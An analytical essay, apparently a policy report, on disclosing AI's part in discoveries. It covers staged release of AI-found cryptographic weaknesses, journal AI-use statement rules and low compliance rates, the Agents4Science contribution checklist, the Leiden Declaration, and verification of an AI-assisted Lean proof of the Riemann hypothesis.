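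Speed is the wrong priority for this statement. If the companies had announced their findings months ago without guidance for users, speculation would have lasted longer. The public also cannot contradict a company that exaggerates a secret discovery to advertise its models. The American and British governments confirmed that these discoveries were real, which makes exaggeration less of a worry here, and a mandate could require such confirmation before a company announces a discovery.

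The companies chose to report confidentially to the government. This gives defenders a head start and lets the state see what unreleased models can do, but it prevents public scrutiny. How well it works depends largely on which agency receives the report. The NSA can use weaknesses in other people's encryption, so it may prefer to keep one secret for longer than the public interest requires. Soghoian argues that the US process for deciding whether to reveal flaws known to the government favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

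There is no evidence that the NSA misused these reports, and it issued a warning. But outsiders can't tell how long it waited, because the companies have withheld the dates. A law could set a deadline and require companies to send the same report to NIST. The law would not help a foreign government that lacks Britain's classified channel to Washington, although its citizens use the same algorithms.

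The companies could also have published a hash commitment to the full record, but the joint statement contains none. The hash would have revealed nothing about the record, provided that the hashed text included a long random string. Without one, anyone could hash every likely algorithm name and look for a match. Once the companies released the record, the hash could help settle who was first and how long the government had known.

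Publishing a single hash would reveal that something had happened. A ledger like the one Anthropic keeps for software flaws could solve this, since one more entry among several thousand hashes would attract no notice. But users learn nothing from the hash today, and after a migration lasting until the 2030s, the finding may come out too late to hold anybody responsible. The hash also can't show that the finding is correct.

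Independent experts can check AI findings before they are made public. On 16 November, Anthropic gave its lattice results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body of 21 academic and industry cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared two weeks later, on the day Anthropic published. It concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks to break the current post-quantum standards, and recommended continuing the migration to those standards. In a footnote on AI use, the reviewers disclosed that they had used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs.

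The review worked well, but a law could not yet rely on CIRG, which advises on how to disclose a break. Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced the group's formation but described it as independent of the company. Otto reported that its website didn't specify how it chooses cases or whether it has any formal authority. No public source indicates whether the group as a whole has seen the withheld findings.

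Each additional reviewer might leak the secret, and a reviewer bound to silence can't reassure the public. Testing an attack without learning how it works would reduce the risk. Anthropic checks some of its attacks by choosing a random key and seeing whether the attack recovers it. An outside reviewer could instead choose the key, keep it secret, and ask the company to find it. This would work only for attacks that take little enough computation to run, and the assurance that there is no immediate threat may mean that the withheld attacks take too much. Checking a more theoretical result takes longer. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack.

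CIRG also asked AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Such a list would be more useful for capability monitoring than a list of successes, because it would show how often the models fail. It can't always be public, since readers might suspect that a widely used algorithm missing from the list of systems that resisted had been broken.

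### Releasing the record in stages

These options can work together, because a provenance record has parts that are dangerous for different lengths of time. A mandate could release them separately:

| Part of the record | Who gets it at once | When the public gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the complete record | Everyone | Immediately |
| That AI contributed, and which standards are unaffected | Government, standards agency | With the first official advice to users |
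| Model, broad human part, date of discovery | Government, standards agency, reviewers | With that advice, unless the government gives a reason for delay |
| Algorithm and severity | The same, plus operators who must act | When critical systems have moved |
| Method | Government and a few reviewers | After the wider migration |

The joint statement met the second requirement three days late and only a small part of the third. The date is the strongest candidate for earlier release because it helps outsiders judge how quickly AI is improving and how promptly officials acted, and an attacker could probably do little with it.

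The most difficult decision is whether to name the algorithm. Keeping the name secret slows attackers who haven't already guessed it, but it also leaves thousands of organisations unable to set priorities. The two governments have responded differently. The NSA wants its networks to speed up immediately and NIST plans a more aggressive timetable, while the NCSC has kept its existing deadlines and insists that they aren't optional. Whitehouse pointed out that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, so the difference may partly reflect how far each country has got in adopting it. Without the name and the severity, independent experts can't judge which government is right.

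Companies would also need some protection when they report. According to Johnson, Anthropic and OpenAI oppose proposals to restrict American AI companies' research on cryptography. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an interest in that conclusion, but it matters for how a mandate is designed. If reporting a weakness led to a ban on looking for more, a company could comply by never testing whether its models can find weaknesses, and the government would lose its earliest warning.

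Someone must decide when each stage ends, and neither the companies nor the NSA would be a neutral judge. Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to help decide whether a vulnerability stays secret. These outsiders could review each delay at fixed intervals and require a new reason for extending it.

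## Journals' AI-use statements and how often authors comply

Academic journals have asked for AI-use statements since 2023, and publishers keep extending the requirement even though few papers in most fields contain one. The share is smaller than for the Linux kernel's AI tag, which maintainers dropped when only about a tenth of changes carried it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required authors to declare AI use, 1,529 had no policy on AI use, 27 banned it and two allowed it without a declaration. By October, nearly 800 more journals had adopted the requirement.

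Journals offer the longest-running test of whether compulsory statements work. Most of the evidence concerns AI that helped to write a paper. Journals ask much less about AI that made the finding, and researchers have barely begun to measure it.

### What authors have to declare

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations that many medical journals follow. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in January. Under *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to state at submission whether they used AI, and authors should describe the use in the cover letter and the paper. Under *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors should name the tool and say what they used it for.

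Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, sets out its rules in *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*. Elsevier sets out its own in *Generative AI policies for journals*, which it updated in June 2026. Manusights, a company that advises authors, summarises the rules of the *Science* journals. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) summarises those of the JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's group of journals, which revised its rules in August.

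| Rules | What authors must state | Where | What they need not declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Tool and purpose | Cover letter and paper | No fixed list |
| Springer Nature | Tool version, dates, prompts and extent of the AI's contribution | AI Use Declaration at the end; Methods for research use | No exemption for copy editing |
| Science journals | Model name and version | Acknowledgments for drafting and translation; methods for data analysis and working code; cover letter | Language refinement, literature searches, help with gathering references |
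| Elsevier | Tool, purpose and extent of human oversight | Separate declaration before the references; Methods for research use | Basic grammar, spelling and punctuation checks; assistive technology for disabled authors |
| JAMA Network | Software, version, maker, dates and what it did | Acknowledgment section; Methods for research use | Grammar and spelling checks |

All five bar AI from authorship because an author must answer for the work, which is the reason Resnik and colleagues give. The ban is close to a consensus among journals, though not among mathematicians. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 97 of 100 journals explicitly refused AI authors and the other three stated no position.

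The exemptions are much less consistent. If an author asks a chatbot to make a discussion section read more smoothly, Science probably counts this as language refinement, which authors need not declare. At Elsevier, the author must declare it if the chatbot substantially changed the sentence structure or the organisation of the text. Springer Nature now wants a declaration, although an earlier version of its page, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, exempted AI-assisted copy editing. An author who submits the same paper to each publisher in turn may have to add or remove the statement between submissions.

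The JAMA Network has also gone beyond disclosure and now bars authors from using AI to draft opinion pieces, letters to the editor or online comments, or to generate references. Editors had noticed a surge of letters and opinion pieces from people with no expertise in the topic, and a growing number of citations to nonexistent papers. An AI-use statement wouldn't have helped much with either problem, because an editor can check a citation without knowing whether AI produced it. According to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), the journals still hold authors responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit.

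Journals' penalties for breaking their AI rules are vague. ICMJE warns that failing to declare AI use may require corrective action, and that journals may treat it as misconduct "in some circumstances". *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) refers all AI-related concerns to the publisher's existing integrity procedures. Elsevier may reject a paper that contains fabricated references, and it advises authors to save prompts, outputs and evidence of their own editing, which editors can ask to see. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reported that when the Science journals lifted their ban on AI-written text in 2023, they let editors reject manuscripts that used AI inappropriately.

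Enforcing AI-use statements depends on editors finding out that authors used AI. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to ask authors about AI use and warns that some may not admit it even when asked.

### When AI made the finding

Suppose instead that an AI agent reads the literature, proposes that an old drug might kill a resistant bacterium, and plans the experiment. Technicians carry it out, the agent analyses the results, and the authors write the paper in their own words. The rules about AI writing don't apply to this paper, and the other rules are short.

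Elsevier requires authors who use AI in their research design or methods to describe that use reproducibly in the Methods section, including the model's name, version and developer. This rule covers the plan and the analysis, but it is less clear where a hypothesis belongs. Elsevier lists generating ideas and identifying research gaps among the ways AI can help authors prepare a manuscript, and its standard declaration for manuscript preparation has one blank for the tool and one for the reason. An author could correctly write that they used a model "in order to generate ideas" whether it supplied the decisive idea or only useless ones.

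According to Manusights' list of the Science rules, authors must report AI use in data generation and analysis in the methods section. The list doesn't mention hypotheses, and it exempts literature searches, although a search that connects two neglected papers can sometimes be the discovery itself.

Springer Nature has the policy closest to a rule about AI discoveries. It sorts AI uses into green (permitted), amber (permitted with human oversight and disclosure) and red (forbidden). Using AI to suggest an experimental approach or spot patterns in exploratory data is amber. Red uses include generating hypotheses, analyses or conclusions "and presenting them as human-derived", and using a language model for core research reasoning without disclosing it.

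Under the framework, an AI-generated hypothesis seems acceptable if the authors disclose its origin, but AI must not determine conclusions or replace scholarly judgement. Authors with a complete record of a discovery made almost entirely by AI can't tell from the policy whether disclosing this would make the paper publishable or get it rejected. That uncertainty gives them a reason to understate the AI's role.

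None of the five sets of rules provides a scale for measuring how much the AI did. Springer Nature asks for the "extent" of the AI's contribution and Elsevier for the extent of human oversight, but each author has to decide what those words mean.

### A common standard

The International Science Council, the Committee on Publication Ethics, the publishers' association STM and the Global Young Academy support a project to replace this patchwork with one standard for reporting AI use in research articles. *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds of consultation, the last of which will refine a draft called the "Vancouver Standard". According to SARUA's *Searching for a common global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research*, the final version is expected early in 2027.

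The second consultation document, *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), pays more attention to discovery than the publishers do. It proposes that authors declare AI use that substantively shapes or replaces human judgement, or otherwise substantively influences the research. To decide, they would ask whether another expert in the field would reasonably need to know about the AI to understand how they did the research or to judge its reliability. Spellchecking and polishing would normally fall below this threshold. Using AI to make a decision that experts usually make themselves would be above it, even if a person later checked the AI's answer, so authors could not argue that a result became theirs when they verified it.

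The document also lists 18 research tasks, beginning with idea generation and hypothesis development, which authors would use to describe what the AI did. With a shared list, a reader could search for every paper in which AI had suggested the hypothesis. "Auditing" computer code could include finding a security flaw, but no category obviously covers proving a theorem.

The list records which tasks the AI did but not how much of each. A scientist who rejected nineteen of a model's suggestions and rewrote the twentieth would tick the same box as one who accepted the first. The standard would apply only to peer-reviewed articles for now, so it would not cover discoveries that companies announce in blog posts, as Anthropic did with some of its findings. Participants in the first consultation did not want it to become a tool for policing authors, so its effect will depend on how journals use it.

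### Estimating AI use from the words

Readers usually can't tell whether AI helped write a particular paper, but researchers can estimate how many papers it helped write, because language models use certain words unusually often and those words have become more common.

He and Bu used a method that treats a large collection of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI writing. A simplified version with one word shows how it works. Suppose that a certain adjective appears in 1% of abstracts that people write alone and in 10% of those that AI writes, and that 2.8% of this year's abstracts contain it. If *a* is the AI share, then:

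0.028 = 0.01 × (1 − *a*) + 0.10 × *a*

This gives *a* = 0.2, or 20%. The real method uses all the adjectives at once and finds the share that makes the observed frequencies most likely. He and Bu applied it to more than 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025.

He and Bu found that AI writing grew at about the same rate in journals with and without AI policies. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that declared using AI for writing. The share of papers declaring it rose from about 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but in that quarter about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that declared it.

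The estimate could be off in either direction. Formulaic technical prose, or English by non-native speakers, can resemble AI writing. He and Bu compared their results with three other methods, which showed similar trends, though agreement was weakest with ZeroGPT, a commercial detector. Similar trends don't prove that the estimated level is right. The full-text sample overrepresented open-access publishers, whose files are easier to download. He and Bu's count of declarations covers the methods and acknowledgments sections, so it may have missed some that authors put elsewhere, as Elsevier asks them to.

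*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) used a different method and found a wider gap between AI use and disclosure. Its researchers looked for words whose frequency was stable before 2020 and then rose in all eight branches of astronomy, which helped to exclude words that spread because of a new research topic. They chose the words using papers from 2023 and 2024 and tested them on papers from 2025 and 2026. They estimated that AI had helped to write 54% of papers in 2025, give or take eight percentage points. Only 0.81% of that year's papers declared AI use, about one for every 66 estimated to have used it.

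The researchers read 150 papers in which their search had detected no declaration, and found none that it had missed. They concluded that fewer than 2% of such papers contain a declaration. But 2% of those papers would be more than twice the number of declarations they found, so the true ratio could be nearer 20 to 1, which would still be a very large gap.

Detectors that judge individual papers have larger errors. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of articles in *JAMA Network Open* as containing AI-generated text by March 2025, although few of their authors declared using AI. Before language models became popular, the same detector had flagged up to 2.2% of a month's articles, presumably in error. It also flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors said they had used a language model. If it misses undeclared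 use equally often, the true share of articles containing AI-generated text was probably about a quarter.

### How many authors declare it

Other researchers have counted declarations. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) searched for a few standard phrases, and the researchers read every statement they found. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* covered 2,046 empirical articles. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) describes two research letters about papers submitted to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examined papers at the machine-learning conference ICLR and the language-processing conference EMNLP.

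| Papers | Share declaring AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Published in leading journals, first quarter of 2025 | 0.43% | He and Bu |
| Astronomy, 2025 | 0.81% | *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* |
| Engineering, 2024 | 1.1% | *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* |
| Engineering, 2025 | 3.7% | The same |
| Medical education | 2.5% | *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* |
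| Submitted to JAMA Network journals | 3.3% | Awesome Capital |
| Submitted to BMJ journals | 5.7% | The same |
| EMNLP | 40% | *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* |
| Submitted to ICLR | 64% | The same |

The dates and search methods differ, so small differences between the rows don't mean much, but those differences can't explain the jump to 40% and 64%. Computer scientists may use AI more and feel less embarrassed about it. The conferences also gave authors an obvious place for the statement, with a free-text section at ICLR and a checklist at EMNLP, and their rates were high without strict enforcement.

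The engineering results support the same conclusion. Most declarations were in Elsevier's journals, which require authors to add a separate section, and the researchers concluded that the figure largely reflects which publishers ask for a declaration. By contrast, about two-thirds of the 76 declarations that He and Bu found were in journals with AI policies, which is close to the share of all the journals that had such a policy (about 70%). Instructions on a journal's website seem to have little effect by themselves. *When disclosure rules are not enough (2026)* notes that He and Bu's data can't establish whether policies caused even the slow rise in declarations.

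These figures don't measure how often authors break the rules, because much of the undeclared use may be exempt. Nearly all the declarations in the astronomy papers were for grammar, clarity or language editing, and the word-counting method is designed to detect this kind of help. An author who uses a model to tidy a paragraph is counted in the 54% but complies with rules that exempt language refinement.

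The figures are even less informative about discovery. He and Bu found many papers that described using AI in experiments, but excluded them because they wanted to count only statements about writing. Word-based methods would miss a finding that AI made and a person wrote up without help, but would probably flag a person's finding if AI translated the paper. These studies therefore can't show how many AI-made discoveries journals have published, or how many authors have hidden AI's part in one.

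### Why an author might stay silent

Some authors don't know the rules or misunderstand them. In *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, editors of health education journals said that authors often left out basic details or put them in the wrong place. One editor had never seen an AI-use statement in the methods section, where the journal's policy suggests putting it. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, writes that many journals require a declaration for "editing" but not for "checking grammar", and that the boundary between the two is unclear.

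Other authors have a reason not to disclose their AI use. He and Bu cite two sets of experiments on how people judge AI users. Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports thirteen experiments in which participants trusted people such as managers, professors and analysts less if they disclosed using AI. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and it fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. In four experiments by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), workers who used AI expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and others did see them that way.

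These experiments are only indirect evidence about journals, since the participants weren't reviewers judging scientific papers. Weaver, Seghers and colleagues do cite studies showing that disclosure can reduce trust in scholarly work. Reviewers who use AI every day might react less strongly, or they might judge work more harshly in a field they know well.

The penalty for being caught could deter authors from hiding AI use only if exposure were likely enough. Suppose an author loses three times as much trust when hidden AI use is exposed as when they declare it. Hiding it then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below one in three. For text polished with AI the chance is far lower, because the estimates apply to groups of papers rather than individual ones, and the detector at *JAMA Network Open* missed most of the papers whose authors had admitted using AI. A journal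 that punished authors on such evidence would also punish some innocent ones.

An AI-made finding may be easier to expose than AI-edited prose, since colleagues might wonder how a small team suddenly produced a result outside its usual field. But scientists earn credit for their ideas, so they have more to lose by declaring that AI had the idea than by declaring that it corrected their English. They may no longer be seen as the discoverers, which would discourage the declarations that capability monitoring needs.

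This arrangement puts honest authors at a disadvantage. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* describes a "transparency paradox", in which people who declare AI use risk having it held against them, people who hide it avoid that risk, and authors learn to under-report. It found no organisation with an appeal procedure for authors who think this has happened to them. Authors who write in a second language probably face the risk more often, since He and Bu found that AI writing had grown faster in countries where English isn't the main language. Matsubara adds that these authors may also worry that, if they don't use AI, awkward English will make a reviewer doubt important results.

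It is unknown how much nondisclosure is deliberate. Weaver, Seghers and colleagues mention a 2026 survey in which about a third of researchers had never disclosed their AI use when publishing. Disclosure rates are higher where publishers ask directly, which suggests that a good part of nondisclosure comes from inattention, which is easier to fix than fear of disclosing.

### Making the declaration ordinary

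One proposed response to the trust penalty is to require every author to declare whether they used AI. Readers can mark down a paper for disclosing AI use much more easily when one paper in a hundred does so than when two-thirds of the papers at a conference do. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues are consulting on a rule that every article must contain a statement, including a "null" one if the authors used no AI above the threshold. Journals already do this for conflicts of interest. Earp and colleagues support a similar routine declaration.

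Requiring authors to state when they used no AI would also make a missing statement easier to interpret, much as GCVE's value "none" does for vulnerability records. Authors who now hide their AI use by omitting the statement would have to write a false one. A journal could act on that more easily than on an omission, and some authors who are willing to omit a disclosure won't write a false statement.

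Schilke and Reimann's results are a reason for caution, because compulsory disclosure didn't remove the penalty. But their experiments compared people who disclosed AI use with people who didn't, so they don't show what happens when nearly everybody discloses it, which is the situation the reply assumes. A null statement might even make matters worse at first, by making authors who claim to have used no AI look better than those who disclose using it. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues acknowledge that singling out AI this way may increase the stigma, and that the arrangement might be useful only for a transitional period.

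Journals can also build the question into the submission form. JMIR (2023), a publisher of medical journals on digital health, has revised its policy several times, and since October 2026 it has asked authors about AI in a dedicated question and published the answer. This makes it almost impossible for authors to forget to address AI use. Software could go further by generating a declaration automatically from its own log, but an author could avoid this by using a different tool. The log would also show how long someone used a model, but not whether that use mattered.

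The ICLR papers show a drawback of routine statements. Some unrelated papers contained the same wording, including an acceptance of full responsibility, which suggests that the authors had copied it instead of describing their own work. Almost half of the ICLR statements listed tasks for which the authors had *not* used AI, the detail that the study's participants considered least necessary. Fewer than half of the participants wanted the statement to name the model, but they were thinking as readers of papers. Someone tracking what AI systems can do would consider the model's name one of the most important details.

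Journals could protect authors by hiding statements about AI writing help from reviewers until the paper has been scored. The editor would still know, and readers would see the statement on publication. Reviewers would still need to see statements about AI that shaped the research in order to judge the methods. Journals could therefore collect the two kinds of statement separately, so that embarrassment about using AI to polish English doesn't affect what authors report about the finding.

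### Agents4Science and the graded checklist

In October 2025, the Agents4Science conference reversed the usual incentive by requiring an AI to be listed as first author and to have contributed substantially to planning, carrying out and writing up the research. People could be co-authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), who organised the conference, describe how it turned out in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*.

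The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253, and human experts also reviewed the 79 with the highest scores. The organisers accepted 48. All 48 named an AI model as first author, and 27% credited more than one.

Each submission had to include a checklist of the AI's part in four stages of the work: developing the hypothesis, designing and implementing the experiments, analysing the data, and writing the paper. Authors gave each stage one of four grades:

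| Grade | Who did the work at that stage |
|---|---|
| A | People, at least 95% |
| B | Mostly people, 50–95% |
| C | Mostly AI, 50–95% |
| D | AI, at least 95% |

For the imaginary drug paper above, the authors might enter D for the hypothesis, B for the experiments, C for the analysis and A for the writing. A reader would learn more from those four letters than from any journal statement now in force, and the authors could write them faster than Elsevier's paragraph.

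The checklist gave more detail than a yes-or-no answer could. Authors reported more human involvement in hypotheses and experimental design, and more AI autonomy in analysis and writing. The most common pattern was D at every stage, reported in 23.3% of submissions. The share was 14.9% among accepted papers, which Bianchi and colleagues take as a sign that better work tended to involve people more.

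That conclusion is plausible but weakly supported. The lower figure represents about seven papers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at all four stages was nearly the same among submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%). Language models also did the first round of reviewing, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave much higher scores than the human experts did.

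The percentages are also hard to interpret, because 95% could refer to hours, words, decisions or importance. If a person spends ten minutes rejecting an AI's first five hypotheses and the sixth is correct, the authors could defend a grade of C or D. The analysis mentions no check of the grades against prompts or logs, but the conference published every checklist, so other researchers can compare a grade with the paper itself.

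The organisers did check the references, using software that searched the web for every cited work. It found matches for all the references in only 111 submissions, about 44%, and flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in each of the others. That result is more useful to a reviewer than a D for writing, and it didn't depend on anyone's honesty.

The organisers also asked authors what had gone wrong with the AI, and many answered even though the question was optional. They described invented references, faulty code, overstated results and ideas that never went beyond the templates the model had seen. These details would help anyone trying to judge what AI systems can do in research, but authors rarely have a reason to volunteer them to an ordinary journal.

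Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a similar checklist covering every stage of research. Journals could easily use the same form, but authors might answer it differently. Agents4Science wanted papers led by AI, so authors who had done half the work themselves had a reason to mark it C. At a journal that reserves authorship for people, the same authors would have a reason to mark it B.

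## Mathematical proofs found by AI and the Leiden Declaration

Anyone with the right training can check a published proof line by line, and a computer can check a proof that someone has translated into a formal language. Reviewers of a medical paper, by contrast, can't rerun the trial, so they rely on the authors to describe what they did. A correct proof is correct whoever or whatever found it, which makes it harder to justify requiring authors to declare that AI helped.

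Many mathematicians declare their use of AI anyway. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). In most journals studied, the share was below 6%, but those figures are older and AI has become much better at mathematics since, so the comparison is rough. Quanta's figure also doesn't count authors who used AI without disclosing it.

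Some of the pressure to declare AI use comes from colleagues. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes checking every new paper in two branches of mathematics during one week in September for an AI-use statement. De Bie also wanted to remind authors, "in a very polite way", of their responsibility to report their methods. Kretschmer wants journals to make the statements compulsory and regards them as an integral part of research, not an extra chore.

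### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met at Leiden University in the Netherlands to discuss the mechanisation of mathematical research. A working group of 16 then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) and published it on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union, the field's worldwide body, endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

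The working group believes AI undermines the way mathematicians credit one another. Models trained on published papers frequently return ideas without properly citing the people who had them. Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often with no paper for other mathematicians to evaluate. These announcements tend to overstate the AI tool's importance and undervalue the human work behind it.

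Most of the duties fall on authors. Each paper should have a section declaring the tools used, including AI, proof assistants and other mathematical software. Because this section covers all software, it doesn't single out people who used AI, which might reduce the loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann measured. Reviewers who use AI should also explain how. Credit and responsibility "should not be given to automated systems", and the human authors alone are responsible for the arguments and citations, even if AI supplied them.

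Since AI tools are bad at attributing ideas, the working group also expects authors to make an effort to find and credit the sources that made a result possible. Authors who can't do this satisfactorily should say so in the paper. An ordinary AI-use statement names the tool, but with this addition readers would also know that the tool may have drawn on work the paper doesn't cite.

The Declaration, which has no section addressed to publishers, calls on learned societies and research funders to lead in developing guidelines on tool declarations, attribution and authorship that would supplement the publishers' own. Societies might require a human description of the central arguments an automated tool produced, or formal verification where appropriate. They should also insist that results appear in peer-reviewed venues, with press releases and blog posts in a supporting role.

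AI companies that work with mathematicians should meet "at minimum" the standards that mathematicians expect of their colleagues. Taken literally, this means that companies should also declare their tools, trace their sources and reserve credit for people. The working group admits that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. They may gain some influence through the money that companies give to mathematics. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are helping to pay for a $15 million Simons Foundation programme that will fund workshops on standards for evaluating AI in mathematics.

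The Declaration is not binding, and some mathematicians declined to sign it. Michael Harris, a member of the working group, writes in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that they declined because they believed an AI system that generates a valid proof should, in certain circumstances, count as its author. Harris replies that keeping authorship human is a political position, and he does not try to deduce it from a universal definition of an author.

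### What a computer can confirm

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note. He wrote that he believed he had, "working with Claude", discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis, if true, limits as tightly as possible how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

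Alpöge released the proof as Lean code and did not publish a paper. Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the code has 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

A very small Lean proof looks like this:

```lean
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
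```

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after the `:=`. The proof is the single word `rfl`, which proves an equation whose two sides work out to the same thing. Lean expands a proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts every step, the statement follows from the axioms. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they thought of it.

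Mathlib, the community's library of formal mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, then the real part of *s* is ½, unless *s* is one of the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, or the point 1, where the function is infinite. People have to judge whether this definition matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean can't.

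Volunteers began checking the code at once. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Their statement and Maier's account describe how the checkers dealt with each thing that could have gone wrong:

| Possible fault | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| The formal statement doesn't mean the Riemann hypothesis | Relied on Mathlib's definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
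| The library proves a different statement | Compared its final theorem with Mathlib's statement, using two independent tools |
| The proof has a gap | Searched for placeholders and confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Lean's kernel contains a bug | Ran other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages |
| The code interferes with the checking | Ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, which can't execute anything |

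Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. As of 22 November, some of the longest checks were still running, and none had rejected the proof.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the work separately and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all the files compiled and that an independently written kernel accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model helped find the proof. The result depended on the kernels; relying on Claude's opinion of the proof would have been a serious conflict of interest. Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can rerun them.

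The proof file settled whether the theorem is true, and none of the checkers needed Alpöge's prompts or the model version. That seriously weakens the reproducibility argument for provenance. CVE reports, cryptographic attacks and scientific papers, by contrast, leave outsiders with at least some doubts that a provenance record could help to settle.

But the Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case, because experts had agreed on its formal statement long before anyone proved it. A new theorem often needs new definitions, and an AI system may write those too. If a file defined a "prime" as a number smaller than itself, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a proof that every "prime" is even. Real errors of this kind are subtler, and the Leiden working group warns that the difficulty with formal proofs lies in translating between what the computer checks and what people mean.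 Readers who know that AI wrote the definitions have a reason to read them first.

Mathematicians still write many proofs in prose alone. AI can produce a wrong argument that closely resembles a right one, so a referee checking a proof by hand benefits from knowing which parts came from a model. Requiring an AI-use statement for prose proofs but not for formally verified ones would make sense if correctness were the only concern.

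### A proof that nobody can yet explain

Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. A prose version he drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, said the length surprised him more than the claim itself. According to Maier, nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end two days after the announcement.

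On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels had accepted it by the next day. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with help from Claude and two other AI tools. The 265-page second draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and some estimates, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses. The guide proves none of the thirteen outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest parts.

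Shortly before these events, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that the real goal is understanding and that solving major problems is only a proxy for it. They accepted that AI can now solve such problems, but thought that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous ones as benchmarks.

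In June the mathematician David Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, imagined a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, ten billion lines long, that no person could follow. He criticised the working group for not addressing whether mathematicians should reject it. The working group's suggestion that societies might require human descriptions of central arguments is a partial answer. A journal that adopted this requirement would have to reject Alpöge's proof for now, although the theorem is true.

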